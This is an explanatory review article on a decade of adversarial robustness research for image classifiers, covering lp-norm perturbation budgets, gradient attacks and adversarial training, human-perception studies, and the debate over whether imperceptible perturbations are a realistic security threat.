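# Were small lp-norm perturbations a realistic safety threat? The debate over a decade of adversarial robustness research

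## What the small-perturbation literature studied and what it claimed

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat", "stop sign" or "the digit 3". Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled pictures sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights. In 2013 two groups of researchers independently published methods for computing a change to an input that makes a trained network give the wrong label. In the more famous demonstration, the change was so slight that people could hardly tell the altered picture from the original.

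By July 2018, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) pointed to well over fifty recent papers, most of them about defences, that set the problem up in nearly the same way. Many of these papers presented small perturbations as a danger to self-driving cars, face recognition or malware filters. Researchers still dispute whether the papers were right about the danger, and whether the work was worth doing even if they were not.

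### The norm-bounded setting

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. The input can look like anything, so a disguise, a spam image drawn from scratch and a subtly altered photograph all qualify. Much of the literature used the term more narrowly, for a picture that the model labelled correctly until someone made a small change (a perturbation) to it.

Security researchers state their assumptions about an attacker in a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes each of these. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. The attacker's knowledge can range from everything about the system, including its weights (a white-box attack), to little more than its answers to queries (a black-box attack). The attacker's options are also limited by what the change must preserve. For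 example, malicious code altered to evade a detector must still do its work.

The standard research problem, the norm-bounded setting, fills in these blanks in one particular way. The attacker receives a random picture from the test set, usually knows the model completely, and may add any change at all provided that its size stays within a perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$ (epsilon). Size means an $l_p$ norm. If $\delta$ is the list of changes to the individual pixel values, then

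$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Taking $p = 2$ gives ordinary Euclidean length. As $p$ grows without limit, the formula tends to the largest single change, which is the $l_\infty$ norm. The $l_0$ "norm" counts how many pixels have changed, so it is not strictly a norm. The table compares two changes to a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

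| Norm | What it measures | One pixel goes from black to white | Every colour value moves by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l_0$ | Number of pixels changed | 1 | 1,024 |
| $l_2$ | Euclidean length | 1.73 | 1.74 |
| $l_\infty$ | Largest change to any value | 1 | 0.031 |

The two changes are nearly the same size in $l_2$, but the other two norms rank them in opposite orders. The choice of norm therefore determines what an attack looks like. An attacker with an $l_\infty$ budget does best by changing every pixel a little, while one with an $l_0$ budget does best by changing a few pixels a lot.

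Within the budget the attacker looks for the change that does most harm:

$$\delta_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights and $L$ the loss, a number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the picture, and the same calculus serves for both. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small move raises the loss. A one-step attack moves every value by the full budget in that direction:

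$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent is the stronger method. It takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and projects the result back into the budget whenever a step leaves it.

Neither method is sure to find the worst change, because doing so is computationally intractable in general. Researchers therefore report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget, and a stronger attack can only lower that number. For example, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that the same network kept 56.1% accuracy against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% against twenty. These tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection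 of small photographs, with an $l_\infty$ budget of 8 on the usual 0-to-255 scale. A defence can also block the standard attacks without removing the errors, so a serious test needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that such tests had shown, by mid-2018, to be weaker than first reported.

Adversarial training is the defence that follows most directly from the attacker's formula. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

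$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

For each picture drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, an attack first approximates the inner maximum. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model does better on the attacked picture. The next round attacks the updated model, so the attacked pictures change as the model does.

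### Why many tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear classifier to explain how changing each pixel by only 3% can affect a classifier's output. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight $w_i$, adds the products and a constant to get a score, and chooses one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Changing each pixel by $\delta_i$ changes the score by $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$.

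A 32-by-32 colour picture has 3,072 colour values. Suppose every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the attacker can change each value by up to 8/255, about 0.0314. To lower the score, the attacker moves each value by the full amount against the sign of its weight. Each change lowers the score by only $0.01 \times 0.0314 = 0.000314$, but all 3,072 together lower it by about 0.96.

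If a coin toss instead decides the direction of each move, the contributions are as large as before, but about half are positive and half negative, so they nearly cancel. The average total is zero. Because the tosses are independent, the variance of the total is $3{,}072 \times 0.000314^2$, and its standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.017. If the picture's score starts at 0.5, the attacker lowers it to −0.46, which flips the label. Random noise would need a fluctuation of nearly 29 standard deviations to flip it.

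With $n$ inputs, aligned contributions grow like $n$ and random ones like $\sqrt{n}$, so their ratio is $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 55 here and would be about 388 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The size of the weights and the budget cancel out. When the weights differ in size, the ratio is smaller because a few large weights dominate both sums. The attacker's change and the coin-toss change have the same norm, whichever norm one picks, and differ only in direction. Random sampling essentially never finds a direction this harmful.

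Goodfellow and colleagues checked the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The one-step attack, with a budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, raised the error of a linear model that told 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that popular deep networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly because that makes them easy to train, and the same attack raised one such network's error to 89.4%. Their control experiment fits the calculation. Training that network on pictures with random noise of the same size left its error on attacked pictures between 86% and 90%, whereas training it on attacked pictures reduced that error to 17.9%.

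### Where the problem came from

The study of attacks on learned classifiers predates deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, worked on spam filters. Those filters were linear, and a spammer could evade them by misspelling the few words that counted most heavily as signs of spam or by adding words typical of legitimate mail. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems more generally, separating those that corrupt the training data from those that only alter inputs to a trained model. For a while, researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. Šrndić and Laskov reported in 2013 that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past one such detector.

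That attack did not use the detector's gradient, but *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; online copy dated 2017) did. Its detectors counted keywords in PDF files, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal tends to corrupt the file. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get nearly every malicious file past a linear detector. An attacker who did not know the detector, and trained a substitute on 100 files, did almost as well. The paper also alters an image of a handwritten 3 so that the classifier labels it a 7, with a cap on the total change in grey level.

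These experiments also limited how far an input could be changed. Biggio and colleagues meant the distance to reflect the effort or expense of manipulating an input, not whether a person would notice the change. Within the limit, their attacker looked for the input that the classifier would misclassify most confidently.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, mostly at Google and New York University, were trying to understand what deep networks learn. For a given picture, they searched for the change with the smallest $l_2$ norm that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. According to Biggio and Roli, the group expected to see substantial changes to the objects or the background. Instead, the changes were nearly invisible, and a well-known photograph classifier labelled a series of the altered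 pictures "ostrich". The paper called such pictures "adversarial examples", a name still in use.

Two further findings did much to make that paper famous. First, digits under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them were still classified correctly 51% of the time, while computed changes with about a sixteenth of that standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero. Second, images computed to fool one network often fooled others, even networks trained on entirely different examples. In tests across digit classifiers with different designs, the error rate on adversarial examples computed against another classifier ranged from 2% to 87%.

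University groups then took up the subject. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), written at Penn State with a co-author at Carnegie Mellon, presented a taxonomy of threat models for deep networks and an attack that aimed to change few pixels, in the spirit of the $l_0$ norm. The attack ranked pixels by their influence on the chosen wrong label and altered only the most influential ones. On handwritten digits it succeeded 97% of the time while changing about 4% of the pixels on average. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), by much the same team, proposed retraining a network on the probabilities that an earlier copy had produced. This defence cut an attack's success on digits from 95.89% to 0.45%, but later attacks got around it using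 substitute models.

A 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues at MIT made the min-max formula the usual statement of the problem. Earlier researchers had considered the formula but thought the inner maximum too hard to approximate. The MIT group restarted projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, which suggested that the method was about as good as any attack relying on gradients. A digit classifier trained against this method kept 89.3% accuracy under the group's strongest attack, at a budget of 0.3. Photographs were harder, and the CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under attack. It scored 87.3% on unaltered pictures, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. The group called this level of robustness "still far from satisfactory", but also wrote that "secure neural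 networks are within reach" and invited others to attack their models.

### What the work was supposed to show

These papers gave quite different reasons for caring about small perturbations, often within a few sentences of each other. It helps to consider the reasons separately because different evidence bears on each.

The security claim is that attackers could exploit small perturbations against systems in use. In the distillation paper, Papernot and colleagues imagined an attacker "slightly altering the car's body" so that an autonomous vehicle fails to recognise another car and does not stop, and elsewhere a forger whose marks on a cheque make a bank's software read a larger sum. "The threat is real where an adversary can profit from evading detection," they wrote. They said the change had to be small because large changes would be trivial to make and people would notice them. Gilmer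 and colleagues, who collected such statements in order to dispute them, quote broader versions of the claim. Ma and colleagues called the phenomenon a "major security concern in real-world applications of DNNs" (deep neural networks), and Xie and colleagues said that adversarial examples "pose a great security danger to the deployment of commercial machine learning systems". These claims depend on there being an attacker who gains from the error, can get the altered input into the system, and has some reason to prefer a tiny change to a crude one.

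One reason to study the formula even without an attacker is worst-case reliability, meaning how a system performs on the hardest inputs in a stated set rather than on average. The two can differ greatly. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, a digit classifier with ordinary training correctly labeled 99.2% of test digits, but only 6.4% of the same digits after a one-step attack. On this reading, the "attacker" is a search procedure, and a small worst-case loss would guarantee that no change within the budget flips the label. The mathematics goes back to Abraham Wald's statistical work around 1940. Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simple argument for choosing this particular set of inputs. A camera that stores 8 bits per value discards differences below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond differently to two inputs that differ by less than that. Goodfellow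 later wrote, with Gilmer, that he had meant the setting as a toy problem.

The explanatory claim is that small perturbations reveal something about how networks work. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that trained networks have "intrinsic blind spots", and thought of adversarial examples as rare pockets that random sampling would almost never hit. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues compared a trained classifier to a Potemkin village because it works well on natural data but can fail on other inputs. They attributed adversarial examples to too much linearity, whereas earlier speculation had attributed them to extreme nonlinearity. Experiments on how networks respond to their inputs could settle this disagreement about mechanism without anyone knowing whether criminals had ever tried the attack.

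All of these reasons appear on the first pages of the MIT paper. Mądry and colleagues begin with classifiers entering "security-critical systems", say that current models "are not learning the underlying concepts in a robust manner", and promise "a concrete security guarantee that would protect against any adversary". In the formula, "any adversary" means any choice of $\delta$ within the budget. A reader who works in computer security would more naturally take it to mean a person, who need not stay within that budget.

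## Whether a small norm means an unchanged image

The attacker's formula has no term for what a person sees, so the perturbation budget serves as a proxy. This assumes that any image within the budget looks the same as the original, or at least shows the same thing. *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured changes with pixel norms. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and the rest gave no reason.

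An image can stay "the same" in several senses. Gilmer and colleagues call a change indistinguishable if people cannot detect it, and content-preserving if, for example, a picture of a particular person is still clearly of that person. A weaker condition is that the correct label stays the same. Photographs of two different cats both deserve the label "cat", even though people can tell them apart. An indistinguishable change preserves the content, and a content-preserving change normally preserves the label, but neither implication holds in reverse.

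The formula compares the model's answer on the altered picture with the original label $y$, so it assumes only that $y$ is still correct. If the correct label has changed, the formula counts a right answer as an error. The claim that nobody would notice the attack requires a much stronger assumption, that people can't distinguish the altered picture from the original.

### Pictures that look alike but lie far apart

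In a 28 by 28 pixel image that is black on the left and white on the right, moving the edge one pixel to the left turns a column of 28 pixels from black to white. The change is barely visible, but its $l_\infty$ size is 1, the largest possible, and its $l_2$ size is $\sqrt{28}$, about 5.3. An attacker limited to changing each pixel by at most 0.3, a common budget for handwritten digits, could not make this change. The attacker could still change all 784 pixels by 0.3, which gives a much larger $l_2$ size of $0.3 \times \sqrt{784} = 8.4$.

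People can also see the same thing in a photograph after a change with a large norm. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) took two small pictures, of a dog and a horse, that another group had slightly rotated and shifted to fool a classifier, and measured their $l_2$ distances from the originals. People see the same animal, but the distances are at least 15.8. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per colour value allows at most 1.74. Defences built for norm-bounded changes failed against these rotations and shifts.

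Sen and colleagues directly measured when people start to notice a change. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen an alteration until they could just see it. The ten kinds of alteration ranged from a single changed colour value to the patterns that two standard attacks compute. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed attention checks and were included in the analysis.

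In the cat photograph, people noticed a change to a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels only when it reached 35 brightness levels out of 255. The classifier had already switched to "lynx" at 20, so an attacker could fool it without being noticed using changes well above the usual budget of 8. With the one-step attack on the panda, people noticed the change at 4 levels, half the budget, so no single value of $\varepsilon$ can fit both cases. The test was also strict, since participants could return to the original at any time, while someone inspecting images in practice may never see it.

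### Pictures that lie close together but show different things

In the lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) looked for the closest pairs of MNIST digits with different labels. One pair, a 7 and a 9, was 3.21 apart in $l_2$, less than the distance produced by the one-pixel shift of the edge. In $l_0$, $l_1$ and $l_2$, some digits of different classes were closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. In $l_\infty$, the 7 and the 9 were 0.996 apart, almost the maximum. Goodfellow took this as a reason to prefer $l_\infty$ when researchers want to give an altered image its original label without having a person check it, though he added that $l_0$ and $l_1$ can do better in other examples.

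Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 participants online (the abstract of the published version gives 299) and asked each to sort 25 thumbnails into ten categories. Some participants saw unaltered pictures and others saw ordinary adversarial examples. A separate group saw pictures altered by a similar amount, but to mislead people as well as the network. For digits, a team member made these by hand in a photo editor while watching the network's output. For photographs, the team used a gradient attack and steered it towards pictures with a low structural similarity index (SSIM), a score that compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images. The team used adversarially trained networks that Mądry's group had published. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

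| Dataset and size of change | Unaltered | Ordinary adversarial examples | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $l_0$ of 4 to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, $l_2$ of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, $l_\infty$ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The digits are the strongest result. Changing about 35 pixels turned nearly every digit into something else, and Papernot and colleagues' few-pixel attack, which the ordinary examples used, changes about as many. The photograph results are weaker evidence against common practice because the changes were large. Their $l_\infty$ size of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the usual budget, and even the ordinary attack made people less accurate at that size. Sharif and colleagues conceded that lower thresholds might keep people from being fooled. They argued that the norm permits visibly changed pictures, whether or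 not a given attack produces them, and did not claim that published adversarial examples looked different from their originals.

### Labels that change inside the budget

If some changes within the budget alter a picture's correct label, a model whose prediction stays the same under every change within the budget must get the altered pictures wrong. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) looks for such pictures. It defines an invariance-based adversarial example as a changed picture to which people would give a new label but the model still gives the old one. These examples exploit a model that is not sensitive enough, whereas the usual adversarial examples exploit one that is too sensitive.

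They illustrate the problem with a digit classifier that first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so this barely reduces accuracy. It also makes the classifier highly robust to $l_\infty$ perturbations, because a change of 0.4 cannot push a black or white pixel across the threshold. But people can see a stroke of brightness 0.4 on a black background. An attacker can fade a 1 slightly and add the missing strokes of a 4 in grey. A person then sees a 4, but the classifier turns the grey strokes black and still outputs 1.

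The group automated the search for such pictures without using the model under attack. They compared each digit with slightly rotated, shifted, sheared and resized copies of every training digit that had a different label, then altered the original to resemble the closest match as much as the perturbation limit allowed. For the $l_0$ version, they also sorted the changed pixels into clusters and kept only the clusters needed to change the digit.

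*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), by the same five researchers, extended the experiment to a larger budget and to digits altered by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The $l_0$ attack succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, changing about 26 pixels on average. With an $l_\infty$ budget of 0.3, the success rate was 21% for the automatic method and 26% for changes made by hand. With a budget of 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%.

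The group then tested whether models agreed with the new labels. On the successful $l_0$ examples, an undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time, and a network designed for $l_0$ robustness agreed 38% of the time. On the $l_\infty$ examples at 0.3, the undefended network agreed 33% of the time and the adversarially trained one 0%. This $l_\infty$ comparison is fragile because it rests on about 21 pictures, and in the 2019 paper the undefended network had also scored 0% on such examples. More convincingly, the group trained a series of networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often on the altered digits.

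Even a correct proof of robustness does not ensure that a classifier agrees with people about an altered image, because the proof concerns the label the image had before the change. Zhang and colleagues published a digit classifier with a proof that it gives at least 87% of test digits their correct test label under any $l_\infty$ change up to 0.4. On Tramèr and colleagues' 100 automatically generated examples at that limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the proof, but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time.

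Such a model can still do well on ordinary test digits, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to MNIST being too tidy. Its digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so a model can rely on cues that would fail on messier handwriting. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and small changes to the image hardly affect that number. When the group added rotated and shifted digits to the training data, the robust models agreed with people more often, though still less often than an undefended model.

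The paper also gives a general argument. Let $O(x)$ be the label that people would give to picture $x$, and let

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta) \text{ is a different class}\}$$

be the size of the smallest change that turns $x$ into a picture of something else. If the budget is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a robust model gets that picture wrong. If it is smaller, the model may still fail on harmless changes that lie outside the budget, such as a one-pixel shift. A norm can avoid this dilemma only if every harmless change is smaller than every change of class, and for photographs that is plainly false. Jacobsen and colleagues show a picture of a tennis ball in which an invisible change has an $l_2$ size of 24.3, while a change that removes the ball and leaves a strawberry measures 23.2.

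### People and the best CIFAR-10 model

MNIST is a very simple dataset, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues expected the problem to appear on other image tasks only once someone had trained strongly robust models on them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found it on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255. They were investigating why robust accuracy there had barely passed 70% when accuracy on unaltered images was close to 100%.

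They first tested whether more computing power would close the gap. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic pictures from generators of varying quality. Each step of adversarial training cost about nine times as much as an ordinary one. To the results they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and of its training set:

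$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants estimated from the runs, though $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the pictures. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only $E$ remains.

The formula showed that the previous record holder had used too large a network for its computing budget. With better proportions and 500 million training samples, the group's network reached 73.71% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, compared with about 71% for the best earlier models. It scored 93.68% on unaltered pictures. But the fitted curve for robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic pictures of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations,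 which the group estimated would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

To see where the missing 10% might come from, the researchers examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that their best model got wrong under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked pictures, and the three people then labelled the originals. The people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions. They got about 64% of the 2,629 right, which would make their average over the whole test set 90.46% if they labelled the other 7,371 pictures perfectly.

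The group classed 727 attacked pictures as invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most labellers made the same wrong choice as the network, so an attacked horse, for instance, could look like another animal to both.

Invalid pictures account for only 28% of the model's errors. Excluding them raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, but it also raises the estimate for people to 96.46%, leaving a gap of 17 percentage points. The human figures are also rough. All three people belonged to the research team, nobody tested the assumption about the other 7,371 pictures, and the three misclassified more than a tenth of the hard pictures even when these were unaltered. The human figure is close to the predicted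 ceiling of 90%, which is suggestive, but the ceiling is an extrapolation from about $10^{22}$ operations to $10^{30}$.

### How small a budget is small enough

In principle, a smaller budget would solve this problem, since a small enough change cannot alter what a clear picture shows. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument from camera precision gives one safe value, 1/255. But researchers use far larger budgets, 8 times that value for CIFAR-10 and about 76 times for MNIST. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the choice of $l_\infty$ on grounds of camera precision "reasonable but arbitrary", since what people see also depends on how many pixels change.

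For MNIST, an $l_\infty$ budget of 0.3 preserves most labels but not all, and at 0.4 a person altering digits by hand can change their labels. An $l_0$ budget of about 25 pixels is also too large to preserve labels. Smaller $l_\infty$ budgets can still have side effects. Tramèr and colleagues found that when a digit had changed, networks trained with budgets below 0.1 kept the old label more often than an undefended network did. Those changes were larger than the networks' training budgets, so the training had made the networks insensitive to changes beyond the intended range.

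Changes of up to 8/255 mostly preserve the content of CIFAR-10 images, though Bartoldson and colleagues counted about 7% of the test set as becoming invalid. A human study by Sharif and colleagues showed that changes of up to 25/255 do not reliably preserve it. Some defences have aimed to resist changes of 32/255, and Tramèr and colleagues point to earlier work in which changes of that size turned one CIFAR-10 class into another. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, they cite a change of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet category. The $l_2$ norm is especially unreliable for small objects, because covering one up changes few pixels.

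The safe budget also depends on the model under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments by Gaziv and colleagues in which attacks computed against robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks against ordinary ones. A budget that is harmless in tests of weak models can therefore produce invalid pictures as models improve. The right budget varies between pictures too. Some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, and a very small change to a blurry photograph may be enough to make people disagree about it. Sharif and colleagues considered setting a separate budget for each picture, but doing this at scale would require an automatic way to tell when a person's answer would change.

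### Replacing the norm with a perceptual distance

Several researchers have proposed measures that should follow human vision more closely than pixel norms do. SSIM is the best known, but like pixel norms, it can rate the similarity of two images too low or too high. Sharif and colleagues report a score of only 0.36, where 1 means identical, for the horse and its slightly rotated copy. Two portraits that were identical except for the faces, one Judi Dench's and the other Daniel Craig's, scored 0.95, higher than a portrait and a noisy copy of itself.

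Sen and colleagues compared a wider range of measures, using changes that their participants could only just notice. If a measure matched perception, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph would be the same distance from the original, whatever the kind of alteration. The group therefore scored each measure by dividing the largest of these distances by the smallest, so a perfect measure would score 1.

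| Measure | Largest distance divided by smallest, across the three photographs |
|---|---|
| Pixel $l_\infty$ | 14 |
| Pixel $l_3$ | 11 to 18 |
| Pixel $l_2$ | 90 to 143 |
| Distance between a neural network's internal features ($l_2$) | 381 to 683 |
| SSIM (as 1 minus the score) | 11,786 to 56,933 |

Some of the alterations changed a single colour value, and about half of the participants never noticed these at any strength tested. A measure that averages over the whole picture, such as SSIM, puts such a change very close to zero, which makes its ratio enormous. The ratios therefore don't show that $l_\infty$ is a thousand times better than SSIM. With only three photographs, the exact ranking means little. But no measure came near 1, and the more sophisticated ones did not beat the simple norms.

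Measures based on neural networks have the further problem that they depend on the kind of system whose errors are under study. Two pictures count as similar when a network represents them with similar internal features. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, in networks without special training, very different pictures can produce nearly the same features. An attacker who has to keep a picture's features close to the original's could look for such pictures.

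They also prove that the circularity goes beyond neural networks. If some distance always placed pictures with the same correct label closer together than pictures with different labels, anyone could build a perfect classifier by storing one labelled picture of each class and giving every new picture the label of the nearest stored picture. Finding such a distance is therefore at least as hard as solving the classification problem it was meant to help test.

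The proof concerns a perfect distance, and an imperfect one could still be a better guide than a pixel norm. But attacks search for the worst case, so they will tend to find images on which the distance differs from human judgement. Sharif and colleagues recommended that researchers also show their altered images to people.

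## Whether an attacker would need an unnoticeable change

Even a perfect measure of what people notice would not tell us whether attackers have any reason to keep their changes unnoticeable. Gilmer and colleagues, four researchers at Google Brain and one at Princeton, took up this question in 2018. One of the five, Ian Goodfellow, had introduced the one-step attack in a 2014 paper. They criticized only papers that defend against small changes and give security as the reason. They did not object to studying small changes to learn how networks work, or to earlier research on spam filters that had justified the limits it placed on the attacker.

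Their argument runs roughly as follows:

- A defence improves security only against attackers whom the system might really face, so a paper that claims to improve security has to say what those attackers want and what they can do.
- The norm-bounded setting assumes an attacker who receives a random picture and can change it only slightly.
- In the applications that the papers mention, an attacker can usually pick a different input, change it visibly, or get the same result without fooling the classifier.
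- Defences against small changes do little against these other attacks, and many of them make the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs.
- Robustness to small changes is therefore weak evidence that a system is more secure.

Most of the dispute is about what attackers can do in practice, and that depends on the application.

### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by whether they can choose their starting input and by what the finished input must look like or do.

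| What the attacker may submit | Who chooses the starting point | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable: a change that people cannot detect | Chance | None found |
| Content-preserving: any change that keeps the content recognisable | Chance | Streaming a pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious: anything that looks like a genuine input | The attacker | A disguised face at a guarded entrance |
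| Content-constrained: anything that delivers a required payload | The attacker | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained: anything at all | The attacker | Unlocking a stolen phone |

In the boxing example, a pirate wants to get a pay-per-view match past software that looks for copyrighted video. The stream has to show that match, but people watching for free will put up with a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen, and pirates already use such tricks. Similarly, someone who posts intimate pictures to harass a person they know must keep the victim recognisable, but the picture can look heavily edited.

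In the disguised-face example, Gilmer and colleagues imagine a group of people who are banned from a building and want to get any one member inside. The guards don't know the banned faces, but they would stop anyone whose face was covered. Any disguise that passes for an ordinary face will work, however different it is from the face underneath, because the guards never see that face.

A spammer only has to deliver an advertisement and can draw the whole image from scratch. A malware author can submit any program that does what the author intends. A thief alone with a stolen phone can hold anything up to its face-recognition camera.

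To fill the remaining row, the group looked for a real product, service or system that someone would have reason to attack and where the change had to be undetectable. They were "unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability". They accepted that a subtle attack may be easier to deny or may work for longer before anyone detects it. But a defence that stopped only undetectable changes would still let an attacker make a visible change or start from another input. Five people carried out the search and described their scenarios as sketches, and their result doesn't show that no such case exists.

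### The usual examples

In the best-known example, someone alters a stop sign so slightly that drivers see nothing wrong, but a self-driving car fails to stop. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the same person could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it down. A fallen sign defeats the classifier in any light and from any angle, and knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning. A subtle pattern takes expertise to compute and may not work on the actual car. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) also concludes that hiding or removing the sign is easier. Even the physical demonstration by Evtimov and others, which defence papers cited, used alterations that anyone could see.

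The car's designers also have to plan for signs that blow over, junctions that never had a sign, and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs on them, so the car must stay safe when its sign classifier is wrong. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubted the value of a classifier that resisted tiny changes but read ordinary signs less well.

A pattern that looked like dirt or graffiti would probably last about as long on a road sign as a subtle one, because passers-by don't compare the sign with a clean photograph of it. Either could serve an attacker better than removing the sign, since human drivers soon report a missing sign, whereas a pattern might mislead only automated cars, and for weeks.

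The other common stories fit the norm-bounded setting no better:

- **Malware.** Two defence papers assumed that the attacker changes only a few of the features that a detector extracts from a malicious program. Gilmer and colleagues saw no reason for malware authors to start from a random existing program or to stay close to it in the detector's terms. Sophisticated authors already write viruses that encrypt their contents and vary the code that decrypts them.
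- **Face recognition.** In 2016 researchers designed patterned glasses that made software mistake the wearer for someone else. If a guard stands at the door, an intruder would do better with a prosthetic disguise that fools the guard as well. If there is no guard, the intruder has no need to look normal.
- **Number plates.** A driver might want a plate that defeats traffic cameras but looks normal to the police. However, people can review the photographs, and anyone who gets a wrong ticket can challenge it in court. A misread plate would mostly bring in a human reviewer, whereas mud, a retractable cover or a spray that overexposes the photograph would defeat the reviewer too.
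- **Cheques.** If a forger's marks mislead only the bank's software, the bank will reverse the payment sooner, because the stored picture shows a different amount from the one it paid. Ordinary forgery may work better.

The number plate comes closest to needing a subtle change, because the driver has to start from a particular plate and may have to show it to a police officer. All of these judgements rest on the group's reasoning about costs, not on evidence from offenders.

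The setting may be popular for reasons other than how well it fits these cases. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, an online commentary on the paper, suggests that researchers liked the problem because it fits in one short equation and requires no knowledge of any application. *Position* (2025), a paper on provable defences, adds that the setting applies to many kinds of system and that attacks are easy to construct, but argues that research on provable robustness is still not aligned with the security of actual models. The older framing has also survived. The background section of *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes imperceptible perturbations as revealing "a security flaw".

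### Waiting for an ordinary mistake

In the simplest attack that Gilmer and colleagues considered, the test set attack, the attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed made some errors on its test set, so all were open to this attack. They also cited eleven papers whose defences made more errors on unaltered test pictures than an undefended model did, and these extra errors make the attack easier.

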